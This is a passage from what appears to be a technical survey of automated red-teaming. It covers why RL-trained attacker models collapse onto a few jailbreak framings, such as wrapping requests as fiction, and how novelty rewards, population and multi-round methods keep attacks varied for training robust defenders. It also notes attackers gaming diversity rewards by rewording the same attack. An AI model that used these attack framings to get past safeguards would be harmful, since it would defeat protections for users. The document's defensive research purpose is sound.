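Harmless requests need the same treatment as harmful ones. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless commands in the grammatical style of their harmful training requests, which showed whether a model had learned to refuse the style instead of the content. People should also read a sample of the highest-reward attacks and decide whether the defender really did something wrong. They should repeat this as training continues, because grading errors make up a larger share of the attacker's successes as genuine ones become rare.

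## Why trained attackers converge on a few attacks

A trained attacker often converges on a few kinds of attack, even when the constraint set allows many. Researchers call this diversity collapse or mode collapse, and it appeared in the earliest work that used reinforcement learning to train one language model to attack another.

### An early case at DeepMind

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, attacked a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model. Gopher also served as the attacker, and a smaller classifier judged whether each reply was offensive. They compared four ways of producing questions:

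1. In zero-shot generation, they asked the attacker to continue a list of questions and sampled half a million of them.
2. In few-shot generation, they put five of those questions into the attacker's prompt as examples, favoring ones that had drawn offensive replies.
3. In supervised learning, they fine-tuned the attacker on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies.
4. In reinforcement learning, they started from the fine-tuned attacker and rewarded it for offensive replies. They added a KL penalty to keep it from collapsing onto a single question.

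The table compares questions generated by these methods with questions from paid human adversaries. Overlap measures how similar a question's wording is to the closest of 1,000 others, so a higher score means more repetition.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Overlap | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
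| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

A fairly small change in the penalty had a large effect. Lowering the KL weight from 0.4 to 0.3 cut the ratio of penalty to reward from 0.67 to 0.43, because the reward's weight was one minus the KL weight. Offensive replies tripled, and the share of unique three-word sequences fell by more than half. At the lowest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had converged on variations of one question about being invisible.

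Questions sometimes became more effective without becoming much more repetitive. Perez and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter attacker and increasingly favored successful examples in few-shot generation. Offensive replies rose from 5.4% to 13.4%, while overlap in the questions' wording rose only from 33.1 to 33.7. However, the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 6.8% to 36.1%, a shift in content that the overlap measure did not detect.

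### Measuring the loss of variety

More recent attackers converge on one framing rather than one question. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker almost always presented its request as material for a thriller or crime novel. Yun and colleagues report that attackers trained with several earlier methods, including one that rewards novelty, each ended up producing attacks in a single category of harm.

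In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tried to reproduce the first of these findings and track it over time. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was the smaller Phi-4-mini. In each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful goals. Each attack earned a reward of 1 if the judge marked it successful and 0 otherwise. After every two attacker updates, the defender trained on some of the successful attacks. Each of the three runs had 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates.

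To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 goals outside the training set. A separate model converted each attack into an embedding. For goal b after u updates, let d_b(u) be the average cosine distance (a measure based on the angle between two embeddings) over all pairs of valid attacks. The variety retained is

Σ_b d_b(u) / Σ_b d_b(0),

where d_b(0) comes from the untrained attacker. A value of 1 means that attacks on the same goal are as spread out as they were before training, and 0.75 means that they have lost a quarter of their spread.

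By the end, the three runs retained 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of their original variety. Over the same period, the share of goals on which the first attack succeeded against the untrained defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. In two runs, variety first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its original level within two updates. A developer who checked only early in training could have concluded that training made the attacks more varied.

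Part of the decline came from longer attacks, because longer texts tend to have embeddings that are closer together. Comparing attacks of similar length raised the final values to between 0.68 and 0.72. Requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals also rose from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. But attacks can become more alike without all becoming the same type. One run lost about as much variety as the others, even though its successes ended up spread over four types, none above 32%.

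Tava had planned more rounds but ended training early, partly for budget reasons and partly because variety was below the 0.75 threshold in all three runs. Because the decision to stop depended on the results, the reported confidence intervals are too optimistic. The agreement between runs is still informative, although all three used the same test goals and the same judge.

### Six possible causes

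Tava (2026) followed up with *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, which looked for the cause of the narrowing. It used the same models and compared co-training with two variants, one with the defender frozen and one with the attacker's learning rate halved. The table shows how much variety each setup retained.

| Training | After 12 updates | After 24 updates | First update below 0.75 |
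|---|---|---|---|
| Co-training | 0.89 | 0.55 | 16 |
| Frozen defender | 0.50 | 0.52 | 10 |
| Co-training, half learning rate | 1.00 | 0.71 | 19 |

Tava used these runs and the records of the three earlier ones to examine six explanations.

| Possible cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The defender learns to resist some attacks, so fewer still work | Variety also collapsed when the defender was frozen |
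| Some attacks succeed more often than others, even against a fixed defender | Attacks that resembled earlier successes did better in every run |
| The reward makes successful attacks more common | Successful attacks were less varied than the full set from the first update |
| Each update uses only a random sample of up to 512 attacks | The sample was about as varied as the full set |
| A few very large updates push the attacker into a narrow region | The run at half the learning rate had only small updates and still lost 29% of its variety |
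| The measure reflects attack length | Adjusting for length recovered 0.05 to 0.14 of the loss |

The frozen-defender run shows that variety can collapse without a changing defender. It gives weaker support to Tava's conclusion that co-training delays collapse by six updates in this setup. In the three earlier co-trained runs, variety first fell below 0.75 after 10 to 12 updates, about as early as with the frozen defender. After 12 updates, variety was 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 in those runs, so the new co-trained run was unusually varied at 0.89. The frozen run had the lowest variety of all at that point, but there was only one frozen run. It had the same settings as the new co-trained run until the first defender update, and the two already differed by 0.16 before that update.

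Halving the learning rate also slowed the attacker's progress. After 12 updates, 16% of its attacks succeeded, compared with 50% under ordinary co-training. When Tava compared the two at stages where 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, the slower attacker retained less variety (0.75) than the ordinary one (0.93). Much of the slower attacker's apparent advantage after 12 updates may therefore come from having learned less.

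The evidence for an initial advantage is more consistent. For each new attack, Tava found the most similar attack on the same goal from the previous iteration. Over iterations 2 to 12, the new attack succeeded 13 to 14 percentage points more often if the earlier one had succeeded. The gap was about the same in all three runs, and updating the defender did not noticeably reduce it.

Successful attacks were also closer together than the full set in all 72 updates of the earlier runs. A random subset would have about the same average distance between pairs as the full set, so the smaller number of successful attacks doesn't explain the difference. But the 72 comparisons come from only three attackers, each observed repeatedly as it changed, so they are far from independent.

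Both studies are preprints by a single author. They use small open-weight models, one judge and one embedding model, and nobody checked the judge's verdicts by hand. The follow-up ran each training method only once. If the judge wrongly favors fictional framings, for example, some of the attacker's initial advantage could come from the judge's errors instead of the defender's weaknesses.

### How a small advantage grows

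These results suggest a feedback loop. Attacks that succeed slightly more often receive more reward, so training makes them more common, and they then receive even more of the reward in the next batch. A reward based only on success includes no incentive for variety.

Like Bullwinkel and colleagues, Tava trained the attacker with GRPO. Tava used groups of 16 attacks on the same goal. Each update makes attacks that scored above their group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

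Suppose an attacker uses two framings, X and Y, which succeed 35% and 21% of the time. Tava found these rates in iterations 7 to 12 of the co-trained run, for attacks with the most common four-word opening and for all other attacks, respectively. Dividing the gap of 0.14 by the reward's standard deviation, about 0.45, gives X an average advantage about 0.3 higher than Y's. If each update multiplies a framing's probability by the exponential of its average advantage and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, the odds of X against Y grow by a factor of e^0.3, or 1.35, per update. An attacker that initially uses X 10% of the time will use it 80% of the time after 12 updates and 99% after 24.

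A smaller difference in success only slows the process. If the gap were 1 percentage point instead of 14, X would need about 200 updates instead of about 15 to go from 10% to 90%. Real updates are less regular, but attacks in the co-trained run became concentrated in a similar way. The most common opening accounted for 7% to 16% of attacks over iterations 7 to 11 and 83% to 88% over the last four.

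A KL penalty limits how far training can shift the odds of choosing one attack over another. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the exponentially weighted optimum given earlier, in which a gap of g between two attacks' success rates can change the odds by a factor of e^(g/β), where β is the penalty's weight. Tava used a weight of 0.005, so a gap of 0.14 would allow a factor of e^28, more than a trillion. Dividing the reward by its standard deviation loosens the limit further. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that maximizing expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty only opposes it.

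This optimum keeps equally harmful prompts in their original proportions, so it does not explain why the wording within a framing would also narrow. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation that applies to yes-or-no rewards. A real model can represent only some distributions, and the ones with the highest success rates tend to concentrate on a few outputs. When the KL weight is small enough, even a slight gain in success outweighs the loss of variety. This account fits one of the earlier runs, in which the mix of attack types became more even during training but the average distance between attacks of the same type on the same goal fell from 0.208 to 0.130.

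Luck in the first few updates may also influence which framing becomes dominant. If 4% of attacks succeed, a group of 16 contains no successes 52% of the time and exactly one 35% of the time. A lone success has an advantage of 3.9, whereas each success in a group with eight successes has an advantage of 1. Early training therefore strongly reinforces whichever rare attacks happen to work. In the three earlier runs, groups with a lone success supplied 45% to 66% of the total positive advantage over the first three updates, but only 2% to 8% over the last three. Variety kept falling even as that share shrank, so lone successes can't be the whole explanation.

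The feedback loop still lacks a direct test. Tava did not measure whether an update made the rewarded attacks more probable, and did not run an attacker with a different reward. If the loop worked at the level of attack types, types overrepresented among successes should have become more common afterward. The correlation between a type's overrepresentation and its growth in the next iteration was close to zero in the three earlier runs (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01). It was higher in the follow-up's runs (0.30 to 0.65), but each method had only one run. The attacker may also have become more skilled at a framing by using it often, which would make part of the framing's advantage a result of training.

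### Optimal attacks and poor training data

Against a fixed defender, an attacker does best by concentrating on its most successful attack. Late in the co-trained run, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%. An attacker that split its attempts equally between the two groups would succeed 57% of the time, 5 percentage points less than if it used only the most common opening. One reliable attack is also enough for a developer who only wants to know whether the defender can fail.

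The same attacks make poor training data because they leave out most of the defender's other weaknesses. If training removed only the weakness to the common opening, the remaining attacks would still succeed 52% of the time. Keeping the attacks varied lowers the attacker's success rate only a little and may expose the defender to many more of its weaknesses during training.

In theory, the attacker should switch once the defender has learned to resist its favorite framing. But it can learn to use a different framing only if it still produces that framing. If the framing has fallen to 1 in 10,000 of the attacker's outputs, a batch of 1,536 attacks, the number in each of these updates, would contain it only about 14% of the time. Even then, it would earn a reward only if the attack succeeded. The attack success rate could therefore fall to nearly zero while an effective attack remains available,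 so a low rate from an attacker that has converged on a few attacks is weak evidence that worst-case risk is low.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that collapse limited what their defender learned. Co-training with their larger attacker cut the attack success rate on HarmBench from 18.8% to 4.7%, but on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks unlike those in training, the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. AdvGame, starting from the same defender, lowered the rates to 4.7% on HarmBench and 10.3% on DAN, so at least some of the remaining DAN failures were fixable. The two methods differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to variety alone. Bullwinkel and colleagues also kept the defender from the point where the attacker's reward leveled off, because they thought further training might overfit the defender to a narrow set of attacks.

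## Rewards for novelty and other ways to keep attacks varied

Researchers have tried to make attackers produce new kinds of attack by rewarding novelty, giving the attacker a varied list of goals, and retraining the defender so that old attacks stop working. These methods also change which prompts the defender trains on, and therefore which risk the training reduces.

### Rewarding curiosity

Hong and colleagues borrowed the idea of curiosity from reinforcement learning, where it means extra reward for reaching something new. Their attacker maximizes the average of

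R(y) − β · KL(π‖π_ref) − λ_E · log π(x|z) + λ_1 · B_SelfBLEU(x) + λ_2 · B_Cos(x).

Here the attacker π receives an instruction z and writes a prompt x, the defender gives a response y, and the judge gives that response the score R(y). The untrained attacker is π_ref. The first two terms are the usual reward and KL penalty, and the other three encourage variety:

- The entropy bonus, −λ_E · log π(x|z), is larger for prompts that the attacker was unlikely to write, so it spreads the attacker's probability over more prompts.
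- B_SelfBLEU(x) is minus the overlap between the word sequences in x and those in earlier attacks.
- B_Cos(x) is minus the cosine similarity between the embedding of x and the embeddings of earlier attacks, added up over the whole history. It compares meaning as well as wording.

The entropy bonus has no memory. Without the two novelty terms, the best attacker writes x with a probability proportional to

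P(x)^(β/(β+λ_E)) · exp(L(x)/(β+λ_E)).

Suppose β and λ_E are both 0.05, and treat each of the five families as a single prompt. The attacker then writes E 92% of the time and D 7% of the time, compared with 99.4% and 0.6% without the bonus. Those proportions never change, so the attacker can repeat the same few prompts indefinitely. The novelty terms, however, depend on past attacks, so an attack loses value each time the attacker repeats it.

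Hong and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters as the attacker. In one task, it added words to movie reviews to make another GPT-2 model continue them with toxic text. It succeeded about as often as an attacker trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and its attacks were more varied. It also drew more toxic responses from two models that follow instructions. The entropy bonus alone increased variety only slightly, while the word-overlap term increased variety in both wording and meaning. All three terms together worked best. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, was much less effective.

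The attacker also found 196 prompts that drew toxic responses from LLaMA2-7b-chat, according to the judge. The four examples in the paper's main text are ordinary questions with odd answers. In one, the defender answered that a child can't do anything for a parent, and the judge assigned this an 85% probability of being toxic. That answer is wrong and perhaps rude, but not dangerous. A novelty bonus can lead an attacker to find prompts whose responses the judge misclassifies, as well as prompts that expose real weaknesses in the defender.

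### Trading strength for variety

A simple model shows what the attacker gives up for novelty. Suppose an attack earns L(x) + λ(1 − h), with no KL penalty, where h is the share of past attacks from the same family. If the attacker always writes from the family with the highest current reward, the families' shares of past attacks settle at the following values.

| Bonus weight λ | A and B | C | D | E | Average L(x) of attacks |
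|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 or less | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 27.5% | 72.5% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 8.8% | 12.9% | 27.9% | 50.4% | 0.65 |
| 20 | 36.9% | 19.3% | 20.8% | 23.0% | 0.37 |

A small novelty bonus changes nothing, because L(x) is 0.45 higher for E than for D. A larger bonus makes the attacker put less effort into the current worst prompt and reveal more about other weaknesses.

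The shares settle at the values that maximize the average L(x) minus (λ/2) · Σ h_i², where h_i is the share of family i. By Danskin's theorem, the defender lowers that maximum when it takes a small training step on prompts drawn in these shares. The maximum is another penalized worst case, but it does not include the reference distribution P, so E gets no less weight for being rare. The weights depend instead on which attacks the novelty measure treats as the same kind.

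A novelty bonus can help or hurt the defender, depending on its weight λ. Suppose the developers collect 1,000 attacks, and the defender needs 250 from a family to learn to resist that family completely. Without a bonus, the developers fix only family E, and the maximum L(x) falls from 0.95 to 0.50. With λ = 1 or λ = 2, they fix both D and E, and the maximum falls to 0.20. With λ = 20, no family reaches 250 attacks, so the maximum stays at 0.95, and more than a third of the attacks come from families where the defender is nearly always safe. The bonus helps less if the developers can search again after fixing E, because the attacker would then move to D even without it.

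Rewarding novelty only when an attack succeeds avoids most of this waste. If the reward is L(x) · [1 + λ(1 − h)], a new prompt that never draws a harmful response gets no reward, however unusual it is. With λ = 20, the attacker writes E 67% of the time, D 33% of the time and nothing from A, B or C.

### Success as a constraint

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, argue that attackers shouldn't maximize the judge's score at all. If a defender's response scores 0.83 or 0.96, developers want to fix it either way, and the judge is too imprecise for the difference to mean much. Their attacker maximizes variety while keeping the average score above a threshold τ. In simplified form, training solves

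max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of E[ V(x) + λ(R(y) − τ) ],

where V(x) combines the novelty terms, the entropy bonus and the KL penalty. The weight λ rises while the average score is below τ and falls while it is above. A second constraint of the same kind keeps the prompts readable.

Zhao and colleagues also changed the measure of novelty. They describe the earlier cosine term as an average over the whole history. Once the history is long, one new attack barely affects that average, so an attacker can keep earning the reward by repeating one unusual prompt. Zhao and colleagues instead compare each attack with only its 16 nearest neighbors in the history, so 16 repetitions are enough to remove the reward for novelty in meaning.

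With thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the attack success rate ranged from 49% to 87% and was close to the threshold each time. Zhao and colleagues tuned the curiosity method to similar success rates for comparison. At about 87%, their method scored 0.75 for variety in wording and the curiosity method scored 0.57; ordinary reinforcement learning scored 0.04 on the same scale. Variety in meaning was similar, at 0.38 for their method and 0.36 for curiosity. Against Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models, the curiosity method's success rate fell sharply with its default weights, because a fixed novelty bonus has more influence when attacks rarely succeed.

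They also scored the attacks with a second classifier that had played no part in training. Their method's attacks held up better than those from the other two methods, which suggests that these attacks relied less on the first classifier's errors. They then fine-tuned a defender on each method's successful attacks, and the defender trained on their method's attacks was the most resistant.

The constraint weakens the worst-case interpretation, because an attacker that has met the threshold gains nothing from finding a more harmful prompt. With τ = 0.7, an attacker in the five-family example could write 44% E and 56% D, which is useful training data. It could also get the same average score with 73% E and 27% A, but then more than a quarter of its prompts would be almost harmless. Developers can discard the failures before training, as Zhao and colleagues did, but the attacker has still used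 part of its search on them.

### Choosing varied goals first

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) separates the choice of goal from the search for an attack. A language model writes a long list of goals or extracts them from an existing dataset. It also writes a criterion for each goal, which another model uses to judge whether the defender's response achieved the goal. The attacker is rewarded for achieving the goal it was given, so it can't earn this reward by pursuing an easier one.

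Attackers could still use one style for every goal, so Beutel and colleagues have the attacker write several attacks in sequence for each one. From the second attack on, it earns a diversity reward of

1 − max over earlier attacks p′ of sim(φ_style(p), φ_style(p′)),

where p is the new attack and sim is cosine similarity. To get φ_style, they take the embedding of an attack and remove the directions that the batch's goals span, leaving mostly differences in style. They multiply this reward by the success reward, so a new style earns little if the attack fails. They also penalize length, because the attacker could otherwise look more varied by adding arbitrary text.

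They tested jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo and trained three copies of each attacker. The table gives averages over ten attacks per goal.

| Attacker | Variety | Variety of style | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Separate goals, one attack at a time | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
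| Separate goals, sequence with style reward | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The full method produced more varied attacks than the curiosity method and succeeded more often on average. However, the curiosity attackers' success rate varied by ±42 percentage points between copies, so the difference in success is uncertain. Beutel and colleagues also thought the curiosity attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader, despite their measured variety.

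The goals had less influence than the design suggests. The table counts an attack as successful if a general moderation model flagged the response. By the goal-specific criteria, attackers trained on sequences succeeded only 3% of the time, compared with 15% for those trained on one attack at a time and 1% for the curiosity method. The reward averaged the two judgments, and the attackers mostly learned to elicit responses that the moderation model would flag.

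Indirect prompt injection had no general judge, so the goal-specific criterion was the only measure of success. By that criterion, the full method succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker.

Variety did not weaken the attacker's strongest jailbreaks. When Beutel and colleagues took the best of the ten attacks on each goal, both ordinary reinforcement learning and the sequence method succeeded on every goal. A developer who keeps all ten attacks therefore loses little information about the worst case and gains nine other attempts.

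### Grids and proportional sampling

Quality-diversity search keeps attacks varied by storing them in a grid. Samvelyan and colleagues introduced this approach to red-teaming in 2024 as Rainbow Teaming. Developers choose features of an attack, such as its style and category of harm, and each combination of features gets one cell. A language model modifies stored attacks, and a judge compares each new attack only with the one already in its cell. The new attack replaces the stored one if the judge finds it more effective.

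If each of the five families had its own cell, the grid would hold one attack from each family, including E. Training on those attacks would weight the families equally, as a very large additive novelty bonus does. The method also needs more human preparation than reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues point out that people have to design the features, write the instructions for the modifying and judging models, and supply initial attacks. A weakness that doesn't match the chosen features has no cell of its own.

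Lee and colleagues (2024) took another approach and trained the attacker as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a model that learns to produce outputs in proportion to a given score. Yun and colleagues give its loss for a prompt x as

( log π(x) + log Z − log[ P(x) · exp(L(x)/β) ] )²,

where training also adjusts the constant Z. This loss is zero on every prompt only when the attacker samples from Q*, the optimal distribution under a KL penalty. The developers can calculate it for any stored prompt, so the attacker can keep learning from attacks that it has stopped writing. Ordinary policy-gradient methods learn mainly from fresh outputs.

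But the stored prompts must already include the important attacks. Zhao and colleagues note that Lee and colleagues began with 3,003 hand-collected toxic prompts, and argue that matching probabilities to rewards gives the attacker no incentive to search for entirely new kinds of attack.

### Making old attacks stop working

Yun and colleagues change the defender instead of adding a bonus. Their method, Active Attacks, periodically fine-tunes the defender to refuse the attacks found so far, which removes the reward for repeating them. They then reset the attacker to its original parameters and empty its store of past attacks. After five rounds, they train a final defender on the attacks from all the rounds.

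The reset restores framings that the attacker stopped producing as it collapsed. In the five-family example with β = 0.05, if fine-tuning cuts L(x) on E to zero, the optimal new attacker writes D prompts 99.4% of the time, while the previous round's attacker would start out writing them only 0.6% of the time. Tava never reset the attackers, which may be one reason they narrowed even though their defender kept changing.

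This remedy preserves the worst-case interpretation better than a novelty bonus does. Each new attacker still searches for the most harmful prompts against the current defender, and the variety comes from combining attackers trained against different defenders.

Yun and colleagues fine-tuned separate defenders on 1,024 attacks from each method, then tested them against attacks from all the methods. Averaged over four models, defenders trained on Active Attacks resisted 99.7% of attacks, compared with 91.0% for the GFlowNet method alone and 82.9% for reinforcement learning with a novelty reward. Active Attacks prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time against a defender trained on GFlowNet prompts, while GFlowNet prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against a defender trained on Active Attacks. The extra fine-tuning added 78 minutes to a run of about 22.5 hours.

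The attacks were also useful for training other models. Yun and colleagues collected them against a 1.5-billion-parameter model and used them to fine-tune Llama-3.3-70B, which then resisted 99.3% of test attacks, compared with 70.5% when it was fine-tuned on GFlowNet prompts. These rates don't measure the worst case, because the test attacks came from the same set of methods. Yun and colleagues checked that one defender kept its general abilities, but none of their six benchmarks measures whether it refused harmless requests that sound dangerous.

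### New wording for the same strategy

A variety reward can also fail by measuring the wrong kind of variety. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two remedies for attackers that kept presenting requests as crime fiction. Both acted on token entropy, the attacker's uncertainty about which token to write next. The first was an entropy bonus on the first five tokens, where the researchers expected the attacker's strategy to be set. The second, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), rescaled the update from each token to keep the total entropy steady.

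| Measure | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy after training | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Word overlap between attacks | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Distance between embeddings | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |

With OPEFO, the attacker still framed almost every request as fiction. With the entropy bonus, it also used documentaries and training courses as framings, but it still placed the request inside a harmless fictional or professional setting. Raising the bonus's maximum weight from 0.1 to 0.15 made the attacks incoherent.

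Token entropy is a poor measure of how varied an attacker's strategies are, because varying the wording raises it much more easily than varying the strategy. Choosing evenly among ten strategies instead of one adds at most log 10, or 2.3, to the entropy of a whole attack. In an attack of 100 tokens, that is 0.023 per token, whereas the entropy bonus added 0.58 per token.

Measures that compare whole prompts have a similar weakness. In the earlier model of a novelty bonus, if the similarity measure counts 1,000 wordings of E as 1,000 separate kinds, the attacker can rotate through them and collect almost the full bonus every time. It gains nothing by trying D unless λ exceeds 450.

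*PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) found signs of this in two attackers for indirect prompt injection, RL-Hammer and PISmith. The RL-Hammer paper had reported that its attacker earned diversity rewards by changing letter case, rewording, or adding irrelevant text before the same attack. PISmith uses a token-entropy bonus that shrinks once attacks start to succeed.

He and colleagues instead reward the attacker for covering new strategies, meaning new ways of making the defender abandon the user's task:

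1. A language model reads each successful attack and explains how it redirects the defender, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. An algorithm called sparse dictionary learning reduces these explanations to a smaller set of basic strategies, so that each explanation is a combination of a few of them.
3. For each new attack, another language model grades how fully the known strategies explain it. Rescaling the grade gives an explainability score ES between 0 and 1.
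4. The attacker earns a coverage reward of s · (1 − ES), where s is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed, in addition to its ordinary reward for success.
5. The researchers rebuild the set of strategies at regular intervals. They keep the old ones, so the attacker can't earn the reward again by returning to them.

They then trained defenders on each attacker's data, using either reinforcement learning (RL) or supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The last two columns give the highest success rate among three attacks that the defenders had not trained on.

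| Defender and source of training attacks | Training tasks broken | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 68.8% | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE | 70.5% | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL-Hammer | 25.2% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 27.3% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 41.1% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

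PISmith broke more training tasks than RL-Hammer on both models, but its data produced a less robust defender in three of the four comparisons. PIPETTE's data produced the most robust defender in all four. The test covered only 40 tasks, so each task counts for 2.5%. PIPETTE also supplied the largest dataset for each model, so some of its advantage may come from the number of attacks rather than their variety.

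He and colleagues also measured how well each attacker's strategies explained a separate set of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the score leveled off near 0.20 for RL-Hammer and reached about 0.60 for PIPETTE. The gap supports their explanation, but PIPETTE's attacker was trained to maximize the same kind of score. If the grading model counts a reworded attack as a new strategy, the attacker can earn the coverage reward just by rewording. The success rates after training are better evidence because they don't depend on that grader.

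## Repeated rounds and simultaneous training

A set of attacks, however varied, shows the weaknesses of only one defender. Fine-tuning changes the defender, so the worst prompt for the old version may not be the worst for the new one. In the five-family example, fixing E makes D the worst family. Fine-tuning can also create new weaknesses. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) retrained the attacker after each round for this reason.

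### How training can go in circles

Suppose a defender faces two attacks, role-play and translation, and training adjusts a single setting s between 0 and 1. The harm from each attack is

L(role-play) = 0.8(1 − s)² and L(translation) = 0.8s².

The defender starts at s = 0, where it always resists translation but responds harmfully to role-play 80% of the time. The attacker writes role-play prompts, and the developers train the defender on them until s = 1. Role-play now fails, but translation succeeds 80% of the time. The attacker switches to translation, training moves the defender back to s = 0, and the cycle repeats. At the end of every round, that round's attack always fails, but worst-case risk is still 0.80.

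The cycle continues because each round of training uses only the latest attack. A stronger attacker would not end it, because this one already finds the worst prompt every time. At s = 0.5, both attacks would succeed 20% of the time, which is the lowest worst-case risk this defender can reach.

One remedy is to replay old attacks alongside new ones. If the defender minimizes its average harm over all the attacks so far, the best s equals the share of those attacks that used role-play. The table shows worst-case risk after training, assuming the attacker chooses role-play when the two attacks tie.

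| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest attack only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| All attacks so far | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The swings shrink because each new attack makes up a smaller share of the data. In this example, no setting resists both attacks, so replay can only balance the harms from the two. A real defender may be able to resist both attacks but lose its resistance to one when the training data no longer include it. In that case, replay could bring both harms close to zero.

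In fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951, each player trains against the average of its opponent's past strategies. In zero-sum games with finitely many strategies, the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium, even if their latest strategies keep changing.

Developers can also keep a population of saved attackers and defenders and choose how often to use each one. Suppose they have saved the role-play attacker, the translation attacker and the defenders with s = 0 and s = 1, and they use each attacker and each defender half the time. The average harm is then 0.40. A new defender trained against this mixture of attackers settles at s = 0.5 and cuts the harm to 0.20. In game theory, exploitability is the total that the players could gain by switching to their best responses. It is 0.20 before the new defender joins and zero once the developers use only that defender.

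Smaller steps help only if the attacker switches quickly between kinds of attack. Suppose each update moves s a tenth of the way toward the best setting for the current attack, and the attacker then searches again. After seven updates, s passes 0.5 and the attacker switches from role-play to translation. From then on, s stays near the middle and worst-case risk settles at about 0.22. But if the attacker kept writing role-play prompts for another 20 updates, s would reach 0.94 and worst-case risk would rise to 0.71. An attacker that has narrowed to one kind of attack may not switch quickly.

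### Early multi-round methods

MART, short for multi-round automatic red-teaming, uses supervised fine-tuning for both models. Ge and colleagues started with a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model and about 2,400 handwritten prompts, keeping 700 of them for evaluation. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker reads prompts that succeeded in the previous round and writes similar ones.
2. The defender responds, and two reward models score each response for safety and helpfulness.
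3. The researchers train the attacker to turn each old prompt into the new prompts that succeeded.
4. They train the defender on its own responses that scored well for both safety and helpfulness.

After four rounds, the rate of unsafe responses had fallen by as much as 84.7% according to a reward model, but by 53.7% according to human raters. Ge and colleagues report that helpfulness on ordinary prompts stayed stable. By the last round, safety was barely changing and the process yielded few new training examples, so they sampled several responses to each prompt to collect more.

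MART has limited protection against forgetting earlier attacks. The attacker trains on successful prompts from the previous and current rounds, but the defender's new safety data come only from the current round. A prompt that stops working also drops out of the set the attacker uses to generate new prompts, so the attacker may no longer be producing anything similar if the defender later becomes vulnerable to it again. *MTSA* (2025), a later method for multi-turn conversations, uses MART as a baseline.

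Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) use the population approach in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*. They train each new attacker or defender against a mixture of saved opponents, then test every saved attacker against every saved defender and use the results to choose the next mixture. They also use a diversity measure to encourage the attackers to differ. "Multi-round" here also refers to conversations in which the attacker can try again after a refusal.

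Ma and colleagues argue that a population is necessary because the game has the shape of a spinning top, a structure earlier researchers proposed for games of skill. At middling levels of skill, many strategies beat one another in cycles, while there are fewer cycles among the strongest players. A model trained only against its latest opponent can get stuck in the cycles at the middling levels. They also prove that their method converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium. How close it gets in practice depends on how well each new model exploits the mixture of opponents it faces.

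### One model in both roles

More recent methods update the attacker and defender within a single training run. In Self-RedTeam, one model alternates between the two roles, and its reasoning in each role is hidden from the other. The theorem discussed earlier covers only an idealized equilibrium, so the practical case for the method depends on experiments.

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training only the defender on a fixed set of attacks. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests hidden inside elaborate prompts, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4o's. To preserve the model's conversational ability, the last two methods also train it to imitate responses it wrote before safety training.

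| Training | WildJailbreak attack success | HarmBench attack success | DAN attack success | AlpacaEval win rate |
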